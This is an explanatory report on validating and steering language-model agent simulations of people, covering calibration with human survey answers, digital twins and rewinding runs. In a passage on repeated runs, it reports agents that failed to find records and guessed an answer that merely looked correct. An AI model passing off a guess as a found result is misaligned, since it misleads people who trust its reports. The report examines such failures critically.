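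Larooij and Törnberg propose a minimum standard for validation. Validation has to address the outcome or mechanism the simulation is meant to model, the evidence should come from human data or experiments, and the result should hold across several runs. By this standard, the Carnegie Mellon simulation had reasonable support as a model of people leaving a ceremony, but much less as a model of people fleeing a bomb.

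They also share Tang and Törnberg's doubts about the whole method, and suggest that for now it may be most useful for exploring early ideas. The Carnegie Mellon study suggests that experts can help a simulation be useful for more than this, provided that researchers treat the experts' criticism differently from their approval. If an official says that families are missing, researchers can check by counting families, but if she says that the simulation looks right, they learn only that she hasn't noticed a problem.

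Another weakness is that most of the 35 studies report a single run. Cost helps explain why. Larooij and Törnberg give a small example with 100 agents, which takes 100,000 calls to the language model. At June 2025 prices, a run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a better one. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs of each combination, takes 1,000 runs. That would cost $5,000 with the cheapest model and $100,000 with the better one, although they give the second figure as $500,000.

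### An order for the checks

The following order puts the real setting before the experts' opinions, and leaves the expensive checks until the model is worth the money.

1. Observe the real setting and record several things about it. In the town, this means daily litres, which streets use them and at what time of day. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) lists "pattern-oriented modelling" among the traditional ways to check agent-based models. It compares a model with several observed patterns at once, which makes it harder for errors to cancel out unnoticed. The modeller should also put some of the data aside now, such as all the readings from the last drought, and write down how close a match would be good enough. The difference between two ordinary years is a sensible guide, because a model that matches one year more closely than the years match each other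 is probably copying its accidents.

2. Ask experts what is missing. They should see ordinary runs as well as the interesting ones, and give their own expectations before they see the results. At least one should know how language models tend to go wrong, and at least one should know the people being simulated, such as a district nurse who visits residents without mobile phones. For each objection, the modeller notes what changed and what evidence supports the change. If the experts disagree about what residents do, somebody should go and find out.

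3. Test the model on the data put aside. Nobody should change the model between seeing these data and reporting the result. If it fails, the modeller can use the drought readings to improve it, but then they are no longer a fair test and the next version needs new data. The test should also resemble the intended use. A dry fortnight without a notice can't show how people respond to a notice, just as a calm exit can't show how they respond to a bomb threat. If no such data exist, the modeller can test parts of the behaviour in drills or experiments and should say which parts remain untested.

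4. Repeat the runs and report the spread. Suppose paper saves 2,000 litres more than texts on average, and the results for each option typically vary by 3,000 litres from run to run (the standard deviation). With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 1,340 litres, so chance could easily explain the result. With 30 runs of each it falls to about 775, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Ye and colleagues used 30 runs for every condition in their experiments. They also recommend varying the design, such as who talks to whom, separately from the wording, such as whether a persona is a paragraph or a list. More runs make the simulation's own average more precise, but they can't correct a wrong assumption about the residents.

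5. Try another model. The first comparison should be with fixed rules, as in the stadium, because the language model has to earn its extra cost. The second should be with a different language model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) used both kinds of comparison for its own simulation, with three language models and a version based on simple rules, and added a very simple baseline model. If paper wins with one language model and texts win with another, the officers have learned something about language models and very little about their town. If both favour paper, that is mildly reassuring, but the two models probably learned from much of the same text and may share the same mistaken idea of a 71-year-old with a leaflet.

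## Using human answers to correct simulated ones

The surest way to catch a mistake that two language models share is to ask real people the same question. The next problem is how to use their answers. Suppose the town's water company has 200,000 adult customers across the region and wants to know what share of them would stop watering their gardens if the company asked them to. A language model could use the company's short description of each customer to answer for all of them overnight, whereas interviewing even 400 would take weeks.

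### Three ways to combine people and models

Jessica Hullman and colleagues compare three strategies in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. In the first, validate then simulate, researchers show that a model's answers resemble human answers in one setting and then use the model alone in a related one. For example, the water company might find that the model's answers match last year's survey about car washing, then use the model instead of a survey for this year's question about gardens.

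The simulate-then-validate strategy reverses the order. The company tries forty wordings of its request on simulated customers, then tests the best three on real ones. In the third strategy, statistical calibration, the company asks real and simulated customers the same question. It compares the answers from a sample of real customers with the simulated ones to measure the model's error, then uses a formula to remove that error from the estimate for all customers.

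Hullman and colleagues accept the first two strategies for exploration, where a false lead wastes some time. For confirmatory studies, which are meant to establish whether an effect exists or how large it is, they accept only calibration. A good match in one setting doesn't guarantee a small error in another. To use the model alone, a researcher would need to know that its errors are unrelated to whatever they are studying and that its training data didn't include the questions. The companies behind the largest models rarely publish those data.

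The second requirement is harder to meet. Suppose the model overstates savings by 5 litres for customers with mobile phones and understates them by 5 litres for customers without. If the two groups are the same size, the errors cancel in the overall average, but the difference between the groups is wrong by 10 litres, which matters a great deal to someone choosing between texts and paper. High accuracy does not prevent such problems, and Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, yet the 95% confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time. They add that a researcher who could be confident the errors were harmless would no longer need the simulation.

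### Simulated effects that people don't show

In the largest test of substitution they discuss, Cui, Li and Zhou replicated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, matching both their direction and their statistical significance. That rate alone is not a good reason to stop recruiting participants, because the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

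A medical test that comes back positive as often for healthy patients as for sick ones is useless, even if it finds most of the sick ones. If the company tries 100 wordings on simulated customers, and 10 of the wordings would really make a difference, then at these rates the simulation would select 8 of the 10 useful wordings and 75 of the 90 useless ones. That is no better than choosing at random.

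Both percentages are maximums across several models, so this is close to the worst case. Some of the original experiments may also have had too few participants to detect a real effect. Still, the simulated effects were larger on average than the human ones, and the replication rate fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

Simulations may do better at predicting the direction of a large effect. In another study that Hullman and colleagues describe, the simulated effect had the right sign in 10 of 12 cases, and the two failures were among the smaller effects. Simulate then validate can tolerate such errors because real people's responses decide the final result for any wording the simulation keeps. But people never see the wordings it rejects, so a good one may be lost.

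### Digital twins

The nurse's persona describes an invented person, whereas a digital twin is a language-model agent built to answer as a particular real person would, usually based on an interview or a long questionnaire. If twins worked well enough, the company could interview its customers once and put every later question to their twins.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built agents of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews conducted by an AI. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains how they scored each agent against the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of her answers two weeks later, and her agent matches 66% of her answers, the agent scores about 0.83. The interview agents averaged 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The average rose to 0.86 when the agents also had people's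 survey answers, while agents with only demographic facts such as age and sex averaged 0.74. In economic games, where people make choices about money, the interview agents averaged only 0.66.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies with people from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. They also gave the studies' questions to these people's digital twins and compared the answers on 164 outcomes.

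| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here means one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. A twin that picks 6 when the person picked 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Hundreds of answers per person barely improved accuracy over demographic facts alone, but they did improve the correlation, which measures whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers.

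Two sets of simulated answers can be equally far from the human answers but differ in how well they rank people. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Demographic agents might answer 3 for both, which is wrong by one point each time. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which is just as far off but puts the two people in the right order. Correcting an average depends on getting this order right, because a formula can subtract a constant error but can't recover the order of people's answers.

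The twins' average answer to a question missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which is typically about as far off as the average of eight randomly chosen people. A company that wants only an average could do as well by asking a dozen customers.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured success differently. Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. Under the first method, an agent gets credit for predicting that most people own a phone and few own a boat. Peng and colleagues also complain that the interview data aren't public, so outsiders can't judge how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

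Interviews may be better material than questionnaires for building digital twins. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that interview-based agents beat demographic personas, while survey-based twins did not. A fair test would be to build both kinds of twin for the same people and give them the same new questions.

The pattern of errors is also worrying for the water company. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and they tracked people less well on questions where one answer looks more respectable than the others. "Would you save water in a drought?" is such a question, since "yes" is clearly the more respectable answer. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall than GPT-4.1.

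Twins predict better when the same people keep answering similar questions. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), twins of chief financial officers predicted individual officers' answers to a recurring survey, and the predictions improved with more information. The predictions were weak for officers new to the survey, and the researchers conclude that the model complements the survey rather than replacing it. If the survey stopped, the twins would soon have no recent answers to work from.

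### Correcting an average

Calibration can work even when the model is wrong. Suppose the water company interviews 400 customers chosen at random, and 58% say they would stop watering. For the same 400 people, 68% of the model's answers are yes, so it overstates willingness by ten points. For a large pool of other customers, 70% of the model's answers are yes. If it overstates willingness by ten points for them too, the true figure is about 60%.

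The general method, prediction-powered inference, writes this as

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{pool}} - \bar f_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average human answer, $\bar f_{\text{sample}}$ is the model's average for the people who answered, and $\bar f_{\text{pool}}$ is its average for the pool. The weight $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much the estimate relies on the model. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $0.58 + (0.70 - 0.68) = 0.60$.

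In this form, the formula starts with the human answers and adjusts them slightly. The model's figure is lower for the 400 sampled customers than for the pool, which suggests the sample contains, by chance, slightly too many reluctant customers. The estimate therefore moves up by two points.

The model's bias cancels because it is in both of the model's averages. If the sample and the pool are both drawn at random from the same population, the difference between those averages is zero on average, so the estimate is correct on average for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the model overstates everything by 30 points. A bad model can still make the estimate noisier, which is why $\lambda$ is tuned.

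#### Why the weight needs tuning

The formula can be rearranged so that everything about the $n$ interviewed people is in one term:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - \lambda f_i) + \lambda \bar f_{\text{pool}}$$

The sample and the pool are independent, so their variances add. With $N$ people in the pool,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - \lambda f)}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}$$

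Model answers are cheap, so $N$ can be large, and the second term then almost vanishes. The first depends on

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y - \lambda f) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)$, measures how closely the human and model answers rise and fall together. If it is less than half of $\mathrm{Var}(f)$, then $\lambda = 1$ gives a noisier estimate than ignoring the model altogether. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight, $\lambda^* = \mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. Putting this back into the expression leaves

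$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $\rho$ (rho) is the correlation between the human and model answers. In practice, researchers keep $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the formula ignores the model and returns the plain human average.

Suppose the correlation for the garden question is 0.2, about the average that Peng and colleagues found for twins. With $\lambda = 1$, the standard error of the 60% estimate is 3.0 percentage points, which is worse than the 2.5 points from the 400 interviews alone. The best weight, about 0.21, gives an estimate of 58.4% with a standard error of 2.4 points. So the company would be wrong to report 60%, and the better estimate hardly differs from the one it got from the interviews alone.

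The benefit is so small because the correlation $\rho$ is squared. The table shows the effective sample size of 400 interviews at different correlations, assuming the best weight and a very large pool.

| Correlation | Variance removed | Equivalent number of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 400 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 417 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 533 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 784 |

A small pool reduces the benefit further. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give the maximum share of variance that can be removed as $\rho^2/(1 + n/N)$. If the company had descriptions of only 600 customers ($N$) besides the 400 ($n$), it could remove at most 2.4% of the variance at a correlation of 0.2. Asking the model about the same 600 people repeatedly wouldn't increase $N$.

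#### What researchers have gained so far

Broska, Howes and van Loon developed the mixed-subjects design, which applies this method to experiments. Researchers use it to calculate how many human participants a combined sample is equivalent to, or which mix of human and model answers to buy with a fixed budget. Hullman and colleagues, who include Broska, report that adding 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones made the sample equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. Another team, working with 100 human answers from each of two large surveys, gained up to 14%.

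These gains are modest, and Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human answers to measure the model's error reliably would be just as happy using those answers alone. They often would. The exceptions are studies where interviews are expensive and a small gain in precision matters a lot, such as trials of health programmes.

Comparing two options is harder than estimating one average. Suppose every twin uses 10 litres less after a leaflet than after a text, and real customers do too. The twins reproduce the effect perfectly, but they contain no information about which customers use more or less than others who received the same notice. That information could substitute for missing interviews, so the correlation has to be calculated within each group.

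Wang and colleagues calculated this correlation for 12 classic experiments in the Twin-2K-500 data and found a median of 0.028. In an experiment on how framing affects choices, the standardised effect was 0.76 in people and 0.94 in their twins, but the correlation was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the twins showed an effect in the opposite direction from people. Whether twins reproduce the average effect therefore doesn't show whether they can reduce the number of interviews needed.

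They also work out how high the correlation must be for twins to fill a gap in a planned sample. If researchers have 90% of the participants they wanted, twins can make up the missing precision only if the correlation is at least 0.32 ($\rho^2 > 0.1$). None of the 12 experiments had a correlation that high.

### Placing the real respondents

The value of a model varies by question. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) study how to divide a fixed number of human answers among several questions when a model can answer all of them.

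Their key quantity is rectification difficulty, the variance in human answers to a question that remains after making the best use of the model's predictions. In the notation above, it is $A_q = \mathrm{Var}(Y_q - \lambda_q^* f_q)$ for question $q$. With a large pool and $n_q$ human answers, the corrected estimate has variance $A_q/n_q$.

Difficulty is different from inaccuracy. If a model overstates every customer's water use by exactly 20 litres, the correction removes the whole error and the difficulty is zero. A model that gives every customer the true average gets the total exactly right but doesn't reduce the number of interviews needed.

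Let $w_q$ be the importance of a question and $c_q$ the cost of one human answer to it. The aim is to minimise the sum of $w_q A_q/n_q$ without exceeding the budget. One more answer to a question reduces its term by about $w_q A_q/n_q^2$, so the reduction per pound spent is $w_q A_q/(c_q n_q^2)$. If this were higher for one question than for another, moving money to the first would lower the total. At the best division it is therefore the same for every question, which gives

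$$n_q \propto \sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}$$

Suppose the company has two equally important questions that cost the same to ask. The first, whether the customer has a garden, has a difficulty of 0.04, because the model can predict the answer fairly well from the address. The second, whether the customer would stop watering, has a difficulty of 0.16. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.4, so the second question should get twice as many respondents. With 500 people, 167 answer the first and 333 the second. The two variances add up to $0.04/167 + 0.16/333 = 0.00072$. An even split of 250 each gives 0.00080, so the rule reduces the total by 10%. The company would need about 556 people to do as well with an even split.

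Nobody knows the difficulty of a new question before people have answered it. Ye and Yoganarasimhan therefore train a statistical model on old surveys that have both human and model answers, and use it to predict a question's difficulty from its wording and answer options. If the prediction is wrong, the company interviews too many people about one question and too few about another. The final estimates are then somewhat less precise, but they remain valid because they use only the new answers.

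#### Results on two surveys

The researchers tested this on 68 questions from Twin-2K-500, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and on 133 questions from a large American election survey, with answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They treated the real respondents as the whole population, repeatedly drew small samples from them, and compared the estimates with the full results. The baseline was an even split with plain human averages.

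| | Twin-2K-500 | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in mean squared error, correction only | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Reduction with correction and placement | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Questions where the best weight on the model was zero | 26 of 68 | 40 of 133 |

The improvement looks larger in mean squared error than in percentage points. The typical error fell by about 6% in the first survey and 5% in the second, so an error of 5 points would become about 4.7. The method reduced error by as much as interviewing 12 or 13% more people would have.

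Most of the gain came from reallocating respondents across questions. In the election survey, the model gave nearly identical answers for everyone on the presidential vote and on most questions about Gaza, so the best weight for those answers was zero and the estimates relied entirely on human responses. Giving the model full weight on every question would have been worse than leaving it out, and in Twin-2K-500 it raised the average variance from 0.110 to 0.123.

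Even the gain from placement depends only partly on the language model. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed how to place respondents using only the variability of human answers. In an appendix, Ye and Yoganarasimhan report that his rule reduces the error on the Twin-2K-500 questions by 10.5% without any model answers, while their own rule reduces it by 14.5% when given the true difficulties. Both figures are unrealistic for a new survey because they rely on knowing the results in advance, but the difference suggests that the model's answers contribute about four percentage points. A survey office could probably get much of the benefit by using its old surveys to predict which questions divide people.

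It could also run a small pilot, but this is a poor substitute. With 2,000 answers available, a pilot using ten per question increased the error by 4.6%, because ten answers are too few to estimate the difficulty. A pilot using twenty per question reduced the error by 8.7%, but used two-thirds of the available answers.

### What the correction takes for granted

The formula removes the model's bias only if the people who answered resemble the people in the pool. If the 400 are customers who chose to reply to a letter about water, they probably care more about it than other customers do, so the error measured on them may not apply to the rest. Weighting can help if the company knows how the two groups differ. Wang and colleagues applied a correction from one sample of American partisans to another, but they caution that this can't establish accuracy because the second group never answered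 the questions.

The human answers also have to be new to the model. If a modeller adjusts the prompt until the simulated answers match those of the 400, the measured error shrinks to almost nothing while the error in the pool stays much the same, so the correction is too small. The same happens if the modeller writes people's answers into their personas and then uses those answers to check the twins. As with the drought readings, the company can use each answer to improve the model or to correct its results, but not both.

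These methods also need enough human answers, because their guarantees hold only for large samples. Hullman and colleagues have found that researchers often forget that no method guarantees an unbiased estimate from one small sample. Ten respondents per question are too few to estimate the best weight reliably.

The correction only aligns the model's estimates with the answers people give. If 58% of customers say they would stop watering but only 35% actually do, a perfectly corrected estimate will still be 58%. To estimate water use in litres, the company needs to replace the interview answers with meter readings, which work just as well in the formula.

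### Why interacting agents need something else

When simulated customers answer a survey separately, the modeller can compare each of the 400 people's answers with their simulated twin's and treat the differences as separate pieces of evidence. This doesn't work in the simulated town, because the agents talk to and influence each other. For example, whether an agent waters the beans on day nine depends on a rumour from day four and on neighbours who were reacting to somebody else.

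Even weak correlations between agents' errors can greatly reduce the precision of their average. If the errors of $n$ agents have an average correlation of $r$, their average is only as precise as that of $n/(1 + (n-1)r)$ independent agents. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.02, that is about 48. The survey formula, which assumes independence, would therefore give a standard error less than a quarter of its true size. The problem can arise even among copies of one agent, as the title of *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) indicates.

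More simulation runs don't help, because there is too little human data. The quantity of interest is now what the whole town does, and there is only one real town, which has had one recent drought. Nobody can estimate a correlation from a single observation.

Errors may also grow or shrink as the agents interact, so subtracting ten points at the end could be badly wrong. Suppose people tend to stop watering once three neighbours have stopped. If the model makes everyone slightly too willing to stop, it may start a chain reaction that would never happen in the real town, turning a ten-point error in individual answers into a fifty-point error in the total. In another run, the chain reaction would have started even without the error, which then makes almost no difference. Researchers can't tell from the 400 interviews which case applies, because the customers answered without knowing what their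 neighbours would do.

The formula would work again if the units were whole towns instead of people. A company with records from 40 towns that had gone through water restrictions could simulate each one, compare simulated with actual water use, and use the differences to correct its forecasts for other towns. Forty is a small sample, and few organisations have records of even that many comparable events.

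It is more practical to correct the simulation's inputs. The modeller can use the corrected survey estimate to set how many agents are willing to stop watering on the first morning, before any of them speak. This gives the run a better starting point, but the survey's margin of error doesn't apply to the litres simulated for day fourteen. The modeller can measure the error in that figure only by comparing it with the drought readings set aside.

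## Steering a simulation while it runs

Corrected survey answers can improve the simulated town's starting state, but after that the agents act on their own unless someone intervenes. Suppose the officers are watching the run in which the notice went out by text. On day five, water use jumps by a fifth, and they want to know why.

The modeller pauses the run and opens the records of the agents using the most water to see what each has read, said and done. One of them, Mr Hale, is filling every bucket he owns. The modeller questions him by sending the language model his persona and memories along with the question "Why are you filling buckets?" He answers that a neighbour told him the council would cut off the water on Friday.

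The modeller could now edit the neighbour's message, or change a condition that affects everyone, such as the weather. The modeller could also rewind to day four and fork the run. In one copy the rumour spreads as before, and in the other the council sends a second text denying it. The officers can then compare how much water the two towns use by day fourteen.

A rewind works only if the program has saved everything that affects what happens next, including memories and undelivered messages. If it restores the reservoir but not Mr Hale's memories, the fork will differ from the original in ways nobody intended. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for social simulations, avoids this by replaying the run. The program starts again from the first day, but takes each agent's actions from the record until it reaches the fork, and only then calls the language model. The earlier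 days are therefore identical, and repeating them adds no model charges.

Simulation builders could copy a check from *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robots. With randomness switched off, a restored moment must continue exactly as the original did, or the researchers don't trust the comparison. Many language models can't be made fully repeatable, but the modeller can at least check that the replayed days match the record.

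### A stadium that officials can edit

*WhatIf* offers all these operations on one screen, for 12,278 simulated people at the graduation ceremony described earlier. Its main technical problem was speed. Officials told the researchers that if results take hours, the planning group will already have left. A run has 150 rounds by default, so querying a language model for every agent in every round would take 1.8 million queries.

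The program therefore calls the language model only when an agent's situation changes, for example because of a new announcement, a nearby threat or an instruction from a coordinator. The model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, receives the agent's persona, recent messages, surroundings and a ranked list of exits. It returns a destination and a reason, and sometimes a message to the agent's family or friends. Fixed rules control everything else, including how the agent walks to the exit and slows down in a crowd, how the fire spreads and how the police move. Most rounds take a second or two to run and simulate two or three seconds in the stadium, so officials can watch the crowd at roughly normal speed.

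Officials can drag coordinators, police officers, exits, obstacles and threats around the map, or rewrite the announcement. They can also type or say what they want, and a language model turns the request into commands for them to apply, edit or skip. They can click on an agent to see its persona and latest reasoning, or interview it. The program saves the full state after every round, so officials can start a new branch from any earlier round.

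Because the simulation calls the model rarely, an agent can't reconsider a decision until its situation changes. The researchers acknowledge that this may make behaviour less realistic, especially under extreme stress.

Steering a simulation while it runs also complicates comparisons. When an official edits the announcement, the program makes the agents still in the stadium decide again. If they then leave faster, the cause may have been the new wording or just being asked a second time. To tell which, the officials would need another fork in which they resend the old wording. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) uses a stricter version of this comparison, continuing one frozen history with the original rule, with an altered rule, and with the altered rule put back.

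### Five officials, 259 interventions and three forks

Five emergency professionals from one team tested the tool, including three whose earlier interviews had shaped its design. After a guided tornado exercise, each spent 45 minutes planning for a shooting. Three of the five then compared their results and worked on a shared plan. In the individual planning sessions, the five created 14 simulations and made 259 interventions and three forks.

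Their most useful discovery was that agents with accessibility needs had to cross the whole stadium during the simulated shooting, because only one available exit had a ramp. One official noticed this and objected that "we can't have people crossing the entire field". According to the researchers, the team had never raised this problem in its tabletop exercises, where officials talk through an emergency.

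There was no comparison group, so the study can't show that the officials needed a simulation to notice this. They might have noticed it after an hour with a map and the right question. But the discovery is credible even to someone who distrusts the agents, because it depends on where the ramps are and hardly at all on how a language model simulates fear. The university should check it by walking around the stadium, because the officials also noticed that the simulation left out underground tunnels and some entrances that might serve as emergency exits.

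The evidence for better plans is weaker. The three officials' joint run had the fewest deaths and the most efficient evacuation, but by then all three had practised on the same scenario. The fixed rules also include chance events, such as whether a shot hits someone, so one good run doesn't show that planning together helped.

The officials also found failures. When agents gathered in orderly groups during the shooting, one official interviewed them and learned that they were waiting for their companions to agree on where to go. Another found the agents' interview answers too similar and wondered whether the 12,000 agents differed. A third said that with so many features, it was easy to forget to inspect agents. The logs support this, showing 32 inspections and three interviews in the individual sessions, compared with 259 interventions.

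The researchers call forking central to how the officials explored, but three forks is very few when the officials made an average of 18 interventions per simulation. If someone adds six coordinators, moves the police and rewrites the announcement, and more people then escape, nobody can tell which change helped. That does little harm in a brainstorming session, where the aim is to find ideas worth checking, but the result would be a poor basis for deciding how many police officers to hire.

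### How far to trust an agent's explanation

The official who interviewed the orderly groups was right about the cause. The program makes group members discuss their destination before they move, and forces a decision if they talk for too long. This explanation can be confirmed without relying on the agents, but most are harder to confirm.

Interviewing an agent sends a new request to the language model. The model receives the agent's record and writes a plausible answer for such a person, but it has no access to the calculation that produced the earlier choice. A reason recorded at the time of the choice may also differ from the actual cause. For example, an agent may say that it ran to the north gate to find a friend, when the model picked that gate because it was first on the list.

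A stated reason is still useful because the modeller can test it. If Mr Hale blames the rumour, the modeller can fork the run just before he hears it, remove the neighbour's message and run the fork several times. If he fills his buckets just as often without the rumour, his explanation was wrong.

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) looks for causes inside the language model instead. In a lottery game, the researchers found an internal feature that corresponds to attitudes towards risk and changed the agents' choices by adjusting it. With another technique, they could target a specific degree of risk aversion. This is better evidence of what drives an agent than anything the agent says, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed as a result. But the method requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers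 of a commercial model usually don't have. It also explains only why the simulated person acted, and a real person may have acted for a different reason.

### Editing a conversation and trying again

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of rewinding, and it comes from software debugging. It presents AGDebugger, a tool for developers whose language-model agents work together on tasks. These agents browse the web and write code rather than simulate people, so the study can show how well people steer agents by editing messages, but not whether editing makes simulated behaviour more realistic. Because the tasks have right answers, the researchers could tell whether an edit had worked.

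AGDebugger saves each agent's state before every message, so a developer can go back to an earlier message, rewrite it and let the agents continue from there in a new session. The old session stays available for comparison. The restored state is only approximate. The tool can return a browsing agent to the same web page, but it can't undo changes on the website's servers or unsend an email. A simulated town doesn't have this problem as long as its agents have no access to real services.

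Eight people each had 30 minutes to fix a failed run. In one task, the agents had to find how many at-bats a baseball player had in 1977. They exchanged 71 messages and gave the wrong answer. The participants made 24 edits, of which 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Participants rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5, but only two of the eight got the agents to the right answer.

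Both people who succeeded had edited messages near the beginning. Epperson and colleagues suggest that a late edit has less influence because the model also reads everything that came before it. If so, a denial sent on day five of the rumour would have less effect than an earlier one, because every agent's memory would already contain days of gossip. Two successes are too few to establish this, though.

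Participants also struggled to tell whether an edit had made any difference. Even when the result improved, the cause might have been luck. One participant resorted to capital letters to tell the agents what not to do.

To measure how much luck can matter, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, repeated 54 successful runs by similar teams of agents three times each without changing anything. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs failed at least once when repeated. They had set the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to make its answers as predictable as possible. Changes on live websites may explain some of the failures. The 54 runs were also rare successes among about 600 attempts, so many of them had probably been lucky.

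That second explanation is a concern for anyone who steers a simulation, because a person who keeps editing until a run turns out well, and then stops, is also picking out lucky runs. Luan and colleagues found one repeat in which the agents failed to find the records needed to answer a question about snow in Chicago, then reached the accepted answer by guessing from general weather patterns. An officer who looked only at the final number would have thought the run was repaired.

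### Letting a model do the correcting

Nobody can read every message in a large simulation, so some researchers automate the corrections. *GenSim* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for up to 100,000 agents in which a person or OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews what the agents do. The reviewer scores an action or writes a better version of it. The platform uses these reviews to retrain the language model behind the agents, and the retrained model runs the next round.

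In a simulated job market, retraining raised the average score for reasonable behaviour, and the gain grew over several rounds. Rewritten actions were more useful feedback than scores. GPT-4o both provided the feedback and judged the results, so the experiment shows that agents can learn to behave in ways GPT-4o rates as reasonable, which may not be how real job seekers behave. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and say that checking the scores against human experts would have cost too much.

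A reviewer that rewards reasonable behaviour may also remove behaviour that matters. Filling every bucket in the house because of a rumour isn't very reasonable, but some residents would do it, and the council needs to know what happens if they do.

Retraining also has a much wider effect than editing one message, because it can change how every agent behaves from then on. If water use falls on day six, the modeller can't tell whether the notice worked or the new model simulates thriftier people. It would be safer to retrain between runs, then restart from the first morning and use the same model throughout.

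### When to step in

Interventions are easiest to interpret when the modeller plans them before the run. Zhang and colleagues require researchers to declare each intervention as a scheduled event or a broadcast, with its timing and the people or places it affects. A heatwave that starts on day five of every run is then part of the experiment, and its timing does not depend on whether the officers liked what they saw on day four.

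Fixed checkpoints let people use their judgement during a run, but only at set times. The modeller might pause every run on the evenings of days three, seven and ten, and look at the same twenty agents each time. People naturally investigate the runs that surprise them and leave the others alone, but with fixed checkpoints, a run that confirms the officers' expectations gets as much scrutiny as one that doesn't. The schedule also makes it harder to forget to inspect the runs, as the official in the stadium study did.

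A trigger pauses the run when something specific happens, such as water use jumping by more than 15% in a day or an agent reading a text on a phone it doesn't own. Triggers make sense when problems are rare and a program can recognise them. Luan and colleagues tested one on 536 failed runs. When a monitor found a sign of trouble, such as an agent repeating itself or departing from its plan, the program went back to that step, added an instruction and continued. A single intervention fixed 20% of the runs, compared with 4% for intervening at a random step and 7% for starting again up to three times. The monitor chose both the step and the instruction, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

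A trigger can also flag a problem that would have gone away without help. *RESCUE* tests for this in robots by returning to a saved moment and continuing several times under each possible response. It starts with four continuations and increases the number to sixteen when the result is close. The modeller could do the same after a jump in water use. If the town calms down just as often when nobody denies the rumour, that trigger isn't worth acting on.

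The remaining option is to watch continuously and step in at any moment, as the officials did in the stadium. This suits training and brainstorming, but it takes a lot of attention, and it's hard to know how long to wait before intervening.

A tutoring experiment gives some idea of how people decide whether and when to step in. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed human and language-model monitors a simulated student's reasoning about a brain teaser, a few words at a time. Monitors could step in once with a message. People did so on 74% of the problems, on average 74% of the way through the reasoning. Language models did so on 94% of the problems, on average 24% of the way through. In a fourteen-day simulation, those points would fall on day eleven for people and day four for the models.

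Early help wasn't always needed. On the six problems the student would have solved alone, the models still stepped in 72% of the time, and people 37%. The models also gave away more of the solution. These results are a reason to be careful about putting a language model in charge of corrections, but they don't prove that people correct simulations well. The human part of the experiment had only 50 people and 30 problems, and it compared when and how monitors helped, not whose help worked better.

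A more useful result for simulation designers comes from monitors that saw the student's whole attempt, and whether it had succeeded, before deciding whether and where to step in. These monitors almost never interrupted a student who would have succeeded. Across a larger set of 1,500 problems, the share of interventions that turned a right answer into a wrong one fell from 5.4% to 1.2%.

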